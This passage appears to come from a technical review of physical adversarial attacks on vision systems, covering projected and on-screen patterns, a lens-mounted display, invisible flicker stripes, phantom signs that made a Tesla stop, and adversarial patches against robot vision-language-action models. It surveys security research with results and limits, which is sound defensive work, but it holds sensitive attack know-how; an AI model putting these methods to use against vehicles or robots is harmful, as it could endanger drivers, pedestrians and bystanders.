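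5. Otherwise, it takes a smaller step that makes the pattern less visible, both in the projector picture and in the 18 rendered views.
6. The program cuts off any values that the projector cannot show and returns to step 2, for 30 rounds in total. At the end, it keeps the successful picture with the smallest change.

In the third step, a picture is finished only if it fools every classifier from all 18 viewpoints. The fourth step computes the gradient from the average over all views, so no single awkward angle dominates the pattern.

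Fitting the simulator took about 15 minutes per scene on a laptop, and computing the attack took another 30 to 45 minutes.

### VIPA on unseen viewpoints

The VIPA team projected each method's patterns onto five scenes (a wardrobe, an envelope, a can of hair spray, a jersey and a water jug) and photographed each scene from 20 new viewpoints. They gave the photographs to Inception v3, ConvNeXt v2 and a vision transformer. SPAA and one version of VIPA used a separate pattern for each classifier, while CAPAA and the full VIPA used one pattern for all three. The last three columns show how much the untargeted patterns changed the image at the middle strength setting. A lower colour difference or a higher PSNR or SSIM means a subtler change.

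| Method | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Colour difference | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.3% | 7.2% | 1.70 | 38.5 | 0.963 |
| CAPAA | 56.9% | 18.8% | 1.64 | 39.2 | 0.968 |
| VIPA, separate patterns | 67.1% | 21.8% | 1.54 | 40.3 | 0.975 |
| VIPA | 74.9% | 32.0% | 1.58 | 39.9 | 0.973 |

The full VIPA succeeded most often, with slightly smaller changes than SPAA and CAPAA. The version with separate patterns beat SPAA by 9 points on untargeted attacks, and this gain comes from the simulator and the many views together. The joint loss added another 8 points. CAPAA's large lead over SPAA on untargeted attacks disappeared in this test, where each SPAA pattern was tested only on its own classifier.

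The untargeted rates probably overstate the effect of all four attacks, because they include ordinary errors and the comparison has no row for plain grey light. The targeted rates are better evidence because a classifier is less likely to land on the chosen label by accident. VIPA's targeted rate of 32.0% is more than four times SPAA's, but VIPA failed in about two-thirds of attempts.

The choice of object and target matters about as much as the method. VIPA got the jersey classified as a "sweatshirt" 55.6% of the time and the water jug as a "coffeepot" 17.8% of the time. No method got a teddy bear classified as "sunscreen" from various viewpoints, which the team attributes to the two having little in common. A dark basketball and a leafy potted plant caused problems earlier in the process because the simulator could not reconstruct them well.

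A separate experiment isolates the effect of the number of viewpoints in the loss. Its rates are not comparable with those above because the team had dismantled the original scenes and built three new ones.

| Viewpoints in the loss | 1 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted success | 50.7% | 68.5% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| Targeted success | 10.2% | 20.7% | 29.4% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

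Attack success was still rising at 18 viewpoints. The team stopped there because too many photographs under projected patterns can confuse the software that locates the cameras. But a fitted simulator can render additional viewpoints, so the limit may be computing time. Adding viewpoints also made the pattern slightly more visible, raising the average colour difference from 1.45 to about 1.62.

VIPA's tests used still photographs of stationary objects at close range. Distances are listed only for the envelope scene, where the camera stood 0.63 to 0.75 metres away, at up to 57 degrees to the side. The team tested the patterns on the same three classifiers it had used to compute them, so the results do not show transfer to an unknown model. The experiments involved no object detector, moving camera or robot. A robot arm works at similar distances, but its movements would disturb the exact alignment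 that VIPA's patterns need.

### Whether people would notice

Projector studies usually measure stealth by comparing two photographs, one under the attack and one under plain grey projector light. The simplest of the usual measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the average squared difference between pixel values (MSE):

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

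VIPA's PSNR of 39.9 corresponds to a typical difference of 2.6 levels out of 255, and SPAA's 38.5 to 3.0 levels.

Colour difference, written $\Delta E$, measures the distance between two colours on a scale designed to match human vision. A common rule of thumb puts the smallest difference that people can see between two patches side by side at about 1. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two photographs, $a$ and $b$:

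$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

The averages $\mu$ measure brightness, the variances $\sigma^2$ measure contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ measures whether light and dark parts fall in the same places. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

By these measures, stronger patterns work better but are easier to see. CAPAA's success rate rose from 74.8% to 86.7% as its average colour difference rose from 2.10 to 3.83. A better method can reach a similar success rate with a less visible pattern. In the same test, SPAA needed a colour difference of 4.63 to reach 75.7%, about the rate CAPAA reached at 2.10.

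However, averages over a whole image can hide an obvious mark. A change of 20 levels confined to 2% of the image has a PSNR of 39.1, and so does a change of 2.8 levels spread over all of it. People would easily see the first but might miss the second. In the comparison in *SPAA*, the enlarged coloured square from Nichols and Jasper's method was plainly visible in the photographs, yet it had the best SSIM of any method (0.973 to 0.976, against 0.835 to 0.940 for SPAA) and the lowest colour difference.

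*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) compared such measures with human judgement. In the study, 346 people saw a mix of ordinary photographs and images altered by one of six digital attacks, which recoloured the image or partly regenerated it. They rated each image from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). To pass as unmodified, the altered images needed an average rating within 0.2 of the real ones. None of the six attacks came close, and images from the most convincing one averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs.

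The team then compared 15 automatic measures, including PSNR and SSIM, with the ratings of individual images. None tracked the ratings reliably across all six attacks. The highest correlation was 0.46, for TOPIQ on one attack. SSIM's correlation on that attack was 0.07.

These participants were looking for alterations, and the attacks could change a pixel by any amount, so the ratings do not apply directly to a faint projection on a wall. The ratings still weaken the case for treating a high PSNR or SSIM as proof that people would miss a pattern. The photographs also leave out much of what a bystander would see during a projector attack, such as the beam and its source.

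### Transfer between robot models

Attacks on vision-language-action models face the same transfer problem. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied it with a digital patch pasted into the camera images of a simulated robot arm. They computed the patch using OpenVLA and tested it on other models without using any information about them.

The patch targets the features that the visual encoder passes on to the rest of the model. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map $A$ predicts about 65% of the variation in one model's features from those of another. If $\Delta z$ is the change that the patch causes in the known model's features and $\Delta g$ the change in the unknown model's, then

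$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

$\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches a change in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the error from the part the map does not explain. Unless $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is close to zero, a large enough change in the known model must also change the unknown one. The formula does not guarantee that the robot will fail its task, so the team had to test that separately.

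The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with 400 trials per condition. The first target was a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on all the task groups. The attack reduced its task success rate from 98.3% to 5.8%, while patches from an earlier method left it between 41% and 69%. The rate fell from 97.0% to 43.5% when the target was a set of models, each fine-tuned on one task group.

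The choice of surrogate made a large difference. These results came from a patch computed on a copy of OpenVLA trained on simulated tasks. When the team instead used a copy trained on recordings of real robots, the success rates under attack were 40.3% and 61.5%. All these trials ran in simulation, and the patch could replace any colour it covered, which projected light cannot do.

Both targets also descend from OpenVLA, so they share much of its structure. The π0 model has a different backbone and training data. Lu and colleagues describe it as the hardest case for transfer, although their patch still outperformed the earlier ones on it.

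## Screens as the source of the perturbation

In a real scene, a screen can replace colours almost as freely as the patch that Lu and colleagues pasted into a simulated robot's camera images. The screen's pixels emit their own light, so the attacker does not have to adjust the pattern for the albedo of a road sign or tabletop, and dark colours stay dark. But the pattern is confined to a flat frame that anyone can see, and the attacker has to get that frame into the camera's view. The screens in this section mostly show computed patterns, unlike phantoms, such as a billboard showing an ordinary picture of a stop sign.

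### Dark pixels and daylight

Luminance, measured in candela per square metre (cd/m²), describes how bright a surface looks from a given direction. A typical desktop monitor emits about 300 cd/m² when it shows white. In a lit scene, the glass also reflects some ambient light, which adds to what the pixel emits:

$$L = L_{\max} f^{\gamma} + \frac{r E_a}{\pi}$$

Here $f$ is the signal sent to the pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, $L_{\max}$ is the luminance of full white, $\gamma$ is the screen's gamma, $E_a$ is the ambient illuminance and $r$ is the fraction of ambient light that the screen reflects. For a matte surface, dividing the reflected light by $\pi$ gives the luminance, so a white wall with an albedo of 0.8 has a luminance of $0.8E_a/\pi$.

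Suppose a 300 cd/m² screen reflects 5% of the ambient light and stands beside a wall. The camera has a gamma of 2.2, and its exposure gives the wall a pixel value of 200 out of 255.

| Ambient light | Black pixel | White pixel | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 57 | 255 (clipped) | 198 levels |
| 500 lux | 57 | 255 (clipped) | 198 levels |
| 3,000 lux | 57 | 140 | 83 levels |
| 18,000 lux | 57 | 79 | 22 levels |

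Ambient light limits a projector by raising the darkest value it can produce. As a screen reflects more ambient light, the camera shortens its exposure, so the screen's darkest value stays the same in the image and its brightest value falls. The screen keeps its full range in an office, where SLAP's projector had already lost much of its own, but has little left in full sun.

The table assumes that the screen reflects light evenly in all directions, but glossy glass also acts as a mirror, so a lamp, window or patch of bright sky can cover part of the picture with glare. The glare's position depends on the camera's, which makes the glare hard to include in a simulation.

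### From displayed image to recorded image

Much of the research on how cameras record screens comes from watermarking, where a message hidden in a displayed picture has to survive being photographed with a phone. *NiMark* (2026) simulates this process by changing the perspective, shifting the brightness, and adding moiré and sensor noise. Uneven light from the screen also changes contrast and colour saturation, according to *A Screen-Shooting Resilient Document Image Watermarking Scheme using Deep Neural Network* (2022).

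At close range, these distortions are manageable. *Sim-to-Real* (2025) reports that three earlier watermarking methods misread only 1.4% to 4.7% of the hidden bits when the camera faced the screen directly from 20 to 40 centimetres away. In *A Robust Image Watermarking System Based on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the phone could be tilted by only about 30 degrees. Robots usually see a screen from further away and at less direct angles.

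A screen can show many saturated colours that printer ink cannot reproduce. But the camera alters these colours, as it does projected ones, so the recorded colour depends on both the screen and the camera. Researchers usually use photographs to learn how displayed colours will be recorded, and *ScreenMark* (2024) traces this approach to a 2019 network that Wengrowski and Dana trained on millions of images.

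Seen from 60 degrees to one side, a screen looks half as wide, and many LCD panels also lose contrast and shift in colour. Distance reduces the detail that reaches the model. A 28-inch screen is about 62 centimetres wide. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and its images are 640 pixels wide, the screen covers about 86 pixels at 4 metres and 17 at 20 metres.

Moiré is a pattern of false bands that appears when the camera's pixel grid samples the screen's. If each screen pixel covers 1.05 camera pixels, the two grids go in and out of alignment every 21 camera pixels, producing bands of that width. The effect is strongest when screen and camera pixels are about the same size in the image. For a full-HD 28-inch screen and a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, this happens at about half a metre. At 4 metres, each camera pixel averages more than seven screen pixels across,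 so the screen's grid mostly disappears.

*Moiré Attack (MA)* (2021) uses moiré, the bands that can appear in photographs of screens, as the perturbation. The method simulates a photograph of an LCD and adjusts the simulated sensor noise until the moiré makes a classifier fail. People may accept the bands as a normal flaw in such a photograph. However, an attacker cannot choose a real camera's sensor noise, so this is an attack on image files.

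Most cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the sensor row by row. In the phone used in *Invisible Perturbations*, each row started about 10 microseconds after the one above it, so reading all 3,024 rows took about 30 milliseconds. A 60 Hz screen draws a new picture every 16.7 milliseconds, so if the attacker changes the pattern while the camera is reading a frame, the top of the image can contain the old pattern and the bottom the new one. Many screens also dim themselves by flickering, which a short exposure can record as dark bands.

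### Screens on the object itself

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, used screens to hide a parked car from YOLOv2, an object detector then several years old. They attached a 28-inch and a 32-inch screen to the car's back and side and filmed it with a phone from 4 metres away in an underground car park. They wanted to show a different patch for each range of viewing angles, because a patch computed for one side of a car may look too narrow or be out of sight from another.

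The team first filmed the car with the screens attached and marked the corners of each screen in 471 video frames. A program then pasted a patch into the marked area, varied its brightness, contrast and noise at random, and adjusted it to lower the detector's score. Like SLAP's program, it penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. To decide how many patches to use, the program split the frames by viewing angle, computed a patch for each group, and stopped splitting when the results no longer improved.

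The team tried targeting three scores: the detector's confidence that a box contains any object (objectness), its score for the class "car", and the product of the two. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector did not report a car, for a 45-degree range around the car's back.

| Patches used | Objectness | Class score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 62.4% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% |
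| 3 | 29.4% | 35.4% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 17.4% | 51.9% |

When the attack targeted the class score, switching between two patches instead of using one raised the best result only from 74% to 81%. Adding more patches made the attack worse, perhaps because each one was computed from fewer training frames. On the car's left side, a single fixed patch succeeded in 90% of frames, which is the paper's headline figure, while two patches succeeded in only 12%.

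Adding a screen on the side to the one on the back made a bigger difference, raising the success rate from 43.4% to 74% with one fixed patch per screen. Over a full 90-degree range, the best combination of patches reached 80%. The screens alone do not explain these results, because on the left side, patches computed to lower objectness never hid the car, even though they were shown on the same kind of screen.

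Some of the successes would matter little to a robot, since a car labelled "truck" also counts as hidden. Hoory and colleagues therefore computed patches that also lowered the scores for "bus" and "truck". With these patches, the detector detected no car, bus or truck in 72% of frames, and it often labelled the car as a cake, boat, person or traffic light.

The attack's success rate fell from 80% to 23.2% outdoors at noon on a sunny day, which the team attributes to the bright surroundings and reflections on the screens. Patches computed for YOLOv2 hid the car from YOLOv3 in at most 13.8% of frames and did not transfer to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN, which have a different structure. The success rate was 71% on a Fiat that resembled the original car and 51% on a Toyota of a different colour.

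The team switched the patches by hand as the camera moved. A real attacker would need a sensor to track the camera, and later researchers added one.

### A screen beside the sign

A screen can also change how a detector classifies an object that the screen does not touch. A detector's prediction for one part of an image depends partly on the surrounding area, so a strong enough pattern nearby can change it. Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* with two small robot cars at an indoor intersection. One car carried a seven-inch LCD on its side. The other used a camera and YOLOv5 to classify a separate traffic sign. The researchers tried to make the second car classify a "go straight", "turn" or "pedestrian" sign as a stop sign, so that the first car could cross ahead of it.

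The team assumed that the second car would check its camera against lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A stop sign detected where lidar finds nothing, or finds the other car, might not pass this check. The false stop sign therefore had to appear exactly where the real sign stood. The team built this requirement into the score that the patch $\delta$ maximises:

$$\mathcal{O}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_i\left[p_{\text{stop}}(i)\; p_{\text{obj}}(i)\; \mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b_{\text{sign}})\right]$$

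For each predicted box $b_i$ that overlaps the real sign, $p_{\text{stop}}$ is the probability of "stop sign" and $p_{\text{obj}}$ is the objectness. IoU (intersection over union) is the area shared by the predicted box and the sign's true box, divided by the total area they cover. If both probabilities are 0.9, a perfectly placed box scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The same box shifted by half its width has an IoU of one third, so it scores only 0.27. The IoU term therefore favours a box around the sign over one shifted towards the screen.

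The patch also had to survive the screen and camera, so the team trained a network called SIT-Net (Screen Image Transformation Network) to imitate them. They showed a varied set of patch-like images on the LCD, photographed them, and straightened the photographs using the screen's four corners. SIT-Net, which has only two convolutional layers, learned to turn each displayed image into its photograph. Its training loss combined three terms:

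- the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels
- the difference between the features that a standard image classifier, VGG19, extracts from the two images
- a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels

During optimisation, every candidate patch passed through SIT-Net, a small network, before the program pasted it into the training images. A network this small can learn changes in colour and contrast and some blur, but probably not glare, which depends on the whole scene.

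To adapt the patch to the scene, the team recorded drives with camera and lidar, sorted the images into three groups by the distances of the screen and the sign from the camera, and computed one patch for each group. During an attack, the system selected one of the three patches according to the other car's position. For comparison, the team also computed one fixed patch for all distances and a printed patch.

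For each sign, the table shows the share of about 1,000 frames in which the detector reported a stop sign instead of the real sign, with a confidence above 0.5.

| Real sign | Switching patches | Fixed patch on screen | Printed patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

Switching patches added 3 to 10 percentage points to the success rate. SIT-Net, which models the screen and camera during optimisation, had a much larger effect. Patches computed without it worked well when pasted into images, but their success rate on the real screen fell to zero. Chahe and colleagues did not run the attack without the positional term, so its contribution is unknown.

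The team restricted the printed patch to printable colours, but the optimisation had no model of ink and paper comparable to SIT-Net's model of the screen. This may be part of why the printed patch failed, so the large gap between screen and paper should be interpreted with some caution.

The success rates are also measured per frame, not per decision. If a car waited for five stop-sign detections in a row before reacting, independent errors at a rate of 39.9% would fill a given run of five frames about 1% of the time, although real errors cluster. The team shows sequences from the intersection but does not report how often the second car stopped. Patches computed indoors still worked outdoors at several times of day, although the team saw room for improvement in harsh light.

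The attacker in these tests had full access to the detector, which the team had trained on about 1,800 images of its own signs and cars.

### Patches computed for each scene

Hoory's and Chahe's teams prepared a few patches in advance. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DynamicPAE*, trained a network to generate a new patch from the attacker's current view of the scene. The network takes about 12 milliseconds, less than the 33 milliseconds between frames of a 30-frame-per-second video. Step-by-step optimisation took at least 175 seconds for a batch of 32 images.

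Training such a generator is difficult because the simulated changes in position and lighting make the feedback from the detector very noisy. In early attempts, the network produced almost the same patch for every scene. The team solved this by giving it a second task, reconstructing the part of the image that the patch would cover, and varying the weight of the two tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruct}}$$

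The reconstruction task forces the network to use the surrounding scene to reproduce the covered area. The generator then still produced different patches for different scenes at full attack strength ($\lambda = 1$).

In simulation, the patches reduced the average precision (a combined measure of missed and false detections, where 100% is best) of YOLOv5s from 79.0% to 16.3%. A strong fixed patch reduced it only to 48.2%. The average precision of RT-DETR, a newer transformer-based detector, fell less, from 94.2% to 57.3%.

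There is much less evidence from physical tests. The team ran the generator on a laptop and showed an example in which its patch worked and two fixed patches did not, but the main paper gives no physical success rate. Even with a fast generator, the attack needs a good model of the screen and camera.

### A screen in front of the lens

An attacker who can reach the camera can place a small screen directly in front of it. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* describes such a device, called EvilEye, built from a 1.3-inch display and a beam splitter, a half-reflecting piece of glass. The camera captures the scene through the glass with the display's reflection laid over it. An extra sensor, such as a second camera or a GPS receiver combined with a map of road signs, identifies the object coming into view so that the device can show a pattern computed for that object.

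The splitter passes about half of the scene's light and reflects about half of the display's. Like a projector, the device adds light to the image but cannot darken individual parts of it. Unlike a projector's pattern, the added light does not depend on the target's albedo or distance.

The display is too close to the lens to be in focus, so fine detail is lost. EvilEye therefore used patterns of soft-edged coloured dots. It displayed 10,000 random dot patterns, photographed each one, and subtracted a photograph taken with the display off. It then trained a network called TNet to predict the resulting image from the pattern. TNet's typical error was about 4 levels out of 255. A simpler network that converted each colour separately, as SLAP's model does, had an error of about 24 levels, probably in large part because it cannot represent blur. Because the display and camera move together, TNet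 does not have to be refitted to each new scene, whereas PCNet does.

The team tested the device on model traffic signs 3 centimetres wide, held up to 47 centimetres from the camera to imitate a full-sized sign at 12 metres. The patterns fooled a ResNet-50 classifier in 100% of frames at up to 600 lux and in 88.7% at 3,000 lux. Outdoors, attacks on the detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 were nearly perfect up to 600 lux and weakened in brighter light.

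For direct sunlight, the team put a grey filter in front of the device. The filter blocked about 90% of the scene's light but none of the display's. Success rates exceeded 80% at 60,000 lux, which the filter reduced to the equivalent of about 6,000. The team states that earlier light attacks reached similar rates only below 120 lux. This understates SLAP, which hid a stop sign from YOLOv3 in 96.5% of frames at 300 lux.

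The tests fixed the camera's exposure and white balance, which made the attack easier than it would be against most real cameras. At 120 lux, patterns computed for one detector fooled the other in at least 95% of frames but never fooled the ResNet-50 classifier. Each set of patterns worked only with the camera the team had computed it for.

EvilEye requires the attacker to attach a device to the robot, unlike attacks that use a projector or a distant screen. An attacker with that much access could also cover the lens or replace the camera, but the EvilEye team argues that an opaque cover would trigger the obstruction warnings that many vehicles have, and that a false image would be obvious to anyone reviewing the video later. EvilEye's coloured blobs could pass for a lens flaw, and the attacker can switch them off. The team considers surveillance and authentication cameras the most exposed,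 because people can reach them. Robots left unattended in public or in a repair shop are similarly exposed. The device, slightly larger than an Apple Watch, would still be visible to anyone who inspected the camera.

### Flicker that only the camera records

The rolling shutter that can split a changing screen image in two also allows an attacker to add stripes that people cannot see. People stop noticing flicker at about 50 to 90 flashes per second. A lamp that changes colour thousands of times per second therefore looks steady, but each row of the camera's sensor collects light over a slightly different interval. *Invisible Perturbations* gives the recorded image as

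$$I(x,y) = I_{\text{amb}}(x,y) + I_{\text{sig}}(x,y)\, g(y+\delta), \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{t_e}\int_{0}^{t_e} f(t_y+s)\,ds$$

$I_{\text{amb}}$ is the image under ambient light alone, and $I_{\text{sig}}$ is the part that the lamp would add at full power. The lamp's signal is $f$, and $g(y)$ is its average while row $y$ is exposed. The exposure of row $y$ starts at $t_y$ and lasts $t_e$, and $s$ is the time since it started. The offset $\delta$ accounts for the lamp and camera not being synchronised. The attacker can choose only one colour for each row, so the pattern is always striped.

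The exposure time limits how fine the stripes can be. With rows starting 10 microseconds apart, an exposure of 1/2000 of a second blurs the signal over 50 rows, so a 3,024-row image can hold about 60 separate stripes. At 1/250 of a second, the blur covers 400 rows and the image can hold fewer than eight. The experiments fit this estimate, as targeted attacks on a ResNet-101 classifier succeeded about 94% of the time at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter and stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250.

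Stripes also restrict which wrong labels are possible. The researchers first looked for labels that the classifier already tended towards under striped light and then aimed for those. In simulation, the classifier labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 99% of cases, but a rifle "binoculars" in only 35%.

An attack on a moving car must also keep the stripes in place. If the lamp repeats its signal at a rate slightly different from the camera's frame rate, the stripes roll through the image and the label keeps changing. A car's software might treat this as a fault and hand control back to the driver. The sign also grows and moves in the image as the car approaches, so stripes fixed in the frame would still shift across the sign.

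Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, addressed both problems with their system GhostStripe. It matches the lamp's repetition rate to the camera's frame rate, tracks the car to estimate where the sign appears in the camera's image, and stretches the signal to fit. This keeps the wrong label stable, but the attacker cannot choose the label without knowing when each frame starts. A second version gets this timing from a sensor clipped to the camera's power wire, so the attacker again needs access to the vehicle.

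Guo and colleagues tested both versions outdoors with a camera model from the reference hardware of Baidu's Apollo driving platform. The untargeted version succeeded in up to 94% of frames and the targeted one in up to 97%. The attacker needed to know the camera's specifications and have a copy of the sign classifier. The stripes had little effect on the detector that located the sign, so the system could still find the sign but misclassified it.

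### Robot arms: no published screen test

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown a robot arm an adversarial pattern on a screen. The closest experiments on real arms used patches that stayed the same throughout a task. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) used printed patches. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a fixed patch from only the first part of a task and kept it in place for the rest. In *PASA-KV* (2026), a real arm picked up objects while software inserted the patch into images from its head camera but not its wrist camera, so no camera captured the patch itself.

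Indoor lighting would favour a screen, which keeps its full range of brightness at 500 lux, but the arm's movement would make an attack harder. Flat patches lose much of their effect on wrist cameras because the viewpoint changes so often, according to *Beyond the Patch* (2026), and a screen is just as flat. A wrist camera also comes within about half a metre of the screen, where moiré is strongest. An attacker could switch patterns as the arm moves, as Chahe's team did for a car, but would have to track the arm's position. Even with lidar tracking and full access to the detector, that team's switching patches succeeded in fewer than half of the frames.

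## False objects, false depth and false motion

Chahe's team needed full access to the detector to make it report a false stop sign, but an attacker can do the same without that access by projecting an ordinary picture of one. Full access is also unnecessary for fooling a stereo camera with evenly spaced stripes, or a drone with dots of light that slide across the floor beneath it. The software finds the sign, matches the stripes or measures the dots' drift much as its designers intended, but the result is wrong because the scene is false. Wrong readings are therefore fairly easy to produce, but whether the machine then does something dangerous depends on its other sensors and how much weight its software gives them.

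### Pedestrians and signs made of light

Nassi's team tested two commercial systems. Tesla's Autopilot, in a Model X, steers and brakes, while the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit mounted behind the windshield, only warns the driver through a small display. According to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article that Ben-Gurion University reposted, the team first projected images at night, using a Tesla with the HW2.5 generation of Autopilot hardware. It later moved to billboards and the newer HW3.

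In the pedestrian test, the researchers projected a human figure onto a closed road and drove towards it with the cruise control set at 18 mph (29 km/h). The dashboard showed a person ahead, and the car braked by itself to 14 mph (23 km/h) but did not make an emergency stop.

The team then measured how long a phantom must appear to be recognised. A portable projector running at 24 frames per second showed a stop sign on a white screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla. In each of 24 videos, the sign appeared for a set part of every second, from one frame (about 41 milliseconds) in the shortest to the full second in the longest. The starting point changed from second to second so that the result would not depend on when the sign appeared. The Tesla recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, while an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye.

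A rule that requires several detections in a row would explain such a threshold. If a system accepts a sign only after five consecutive detections at 30 frames per second, it can never accept a 125-millisecond phantom, which covers fewer than four frames. A 416-millisecond phantom covers twelve frames. If the detector finds the sign in 90% of frames and its misses are independent, the chance of five detections in a row is about 93%. Tesla has not published its rule, but an attacker could get past any rule of this kind by showing the picture for longer.

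In the billboard test that Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) describe in *Demo*, a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road stood in for the billboard. The researchers put a stop sign in the upper left corner of a McDonald's advertisement for nine consecutive frames, or 500 milliseconds. A Tesla with Autopilot engaged drove towards the screen and stopped in the middle of the road. On their project page, Nassi and colleagues give the sign's duration as 125 milliseconds, but that is the Mobileye's threshold, and the 500 milliseconds in the demonstration paper fits the Tesla's measured threshold much better. The team also wrote a program that finds the parts of a video frame people are least likely to look at, so that drivers would miss a sign placed there.

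The Mobileye's errors appeared only on its display. The 2019 tests had shown that it accepts projected signs in the wrong colours. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) projected signs onto the leaves of a tree, and the unit still reported them as real when a car drove towards the tree at about 25 km/h. They also changed one number in a printed lottery advertisement from 35 to 30 and fixed the advertisement to the back of a car. The unit in the car behind reported a speed limit of 30 km/h, and also a limit of 50 from another winning number that the researchers had not altered. The same paper describes a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, with no attacker involved in either case.

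### What other sensors would have shown

The Tesla's forward radar and ultrasonic sensors gave it evidence that the pedestrian was not real, but it relied on the camera. This policy makes some sense, because a missing echo is only weak evidence that the road is clear, and ignoring a real pedestrian is far worse than braking for a false one. Driver-assistance radar constantly receives echoes from bridges, signs and manhole covers, so its software commonly discounts stationary objects. People also reflect radar weakly, and ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres. In 2021 Tesla began leaving radar out of new cars, which removed a source of evidence that could contradict the camera.

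Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that a changed billboard picture would not have fooled lidar, because it measures distance and velocity. This is convincing for an image of a pedestrian on the road surface, because lidar would have measured flat asphalt where the camera detected a body 1.7 metres tall. Fake signs are harder to rule out, because a real stop sign is flat too. Lidar would detect a large panel where the television stood, but the software would have to compare the outlines of the panel and the sign to rule out a sign on a post. The coating on real road signs also returns a very strong lidar echo, which a picture on a wall would lack. The team did not test its phantoms on a car with lidar.

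| False object | System | Response | What lidar would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian projected onto the road | Tesla Model X, HW2.5 | Braked from 18 to 14 mph | Flat road |
| Stop sign in a video advertisement | Tesla Model X, HW3 | Stopped in the road | A panel much larger than the sign |
| Speed-limit sign projected onto a tree | Mobileye 630 PRO | Displayed a false limit | Leaves at uneven distances |
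| Speed-limit number in a printed advertisement | Mobileye 630 PRO | Displayed a false limit | The back of a moving vehicle |

The researchers wrote to both companies between early May and 19 October 2020. Tesla answered that Autopilot is "intended for use only with a fully attentive driver" who is ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people do not use it that way. Tesla's answer also largely fails to address the billboard case, because even an attentive driver may not have seen the sign and has no warning before the car brakes. Neither company answered WIRED's request for comment.

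### Why a false object is easier to turn into a wrong action

Errors in perception often have no effect on the vehicle. A missed object may be too far away to matter, or the tracker may keep following it through the missed detections. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 53 papers on attacks on the AI in self-driving cars and defences against them. More than 86% of the papers dealt with perception, and none studied the prediction or planning software that follows it. The team also ran attacks on stop-sign detection in a driving simulator under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole vehicle.

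An attack that hides a real sign has to work in nearly every frame as the car approaches. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second captures about 65 frames. An attack that creates a false sign needs the system to accept it only once, after which the picture can disappear. The detector's training also helps the attacker, because engineers trained it to find signs in poor light and at odd angles.

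Both kinds of attack are dangerous only in situations where the car's perception error leads to a harmful action. Braking from 18 to 14 mph is harmless on an empty road, but the same reaction on a motorway with a lorry close behind is not. The published tests ran at low speed on closed roads. They show that the car reacts, but they don't measure what the reaction would cause in traffic.

### Projected lane lines

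Lane lines affect steering, which a car adjusts continuously, so there is no single decision to accept a line that a safety rule could check. A Ben-Gurion University press statement, published in Power Systems Design's *Researchers Fool Autonomous Vehicles with Phantom Images* (2020), reports that projected lane lines led Tesla's autopilot into the opposite lane.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* measures the effect on a much simpler machine, the Yahboom X3, a small research robot with one camera and no other sensor to check it. A ResNet-18 network took the lower half of each image and returned the coordinates of the point on the road to aim for. A controller turned the horizontal coordinate directly into a steering command. The robot drove normally for 5 seconds at 1 to 2 metres per second, and then a projector beside the track showed false lane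 lines on the floor for 8 seconds. The researchers repeated this 10 times.

Steering deviation is the absolute difference between the steering value in each frame and the average in a run without an attack. It rose from 0.018 in normal driving to 0.274 under the projection. In the paper's log, the steering value equals the target's horizontal coordinate with the sign reversed. If that coordinate runs from −1 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right edge, as is usual, the false lines shifted the target by about a seventh of the image's width.

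| Interference | Steering deviation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| Noise added to the camera images | 0.196 | The robot's software |
| One-step gradient attack on every frame | 0.272 | The robot's software and the network's internals |
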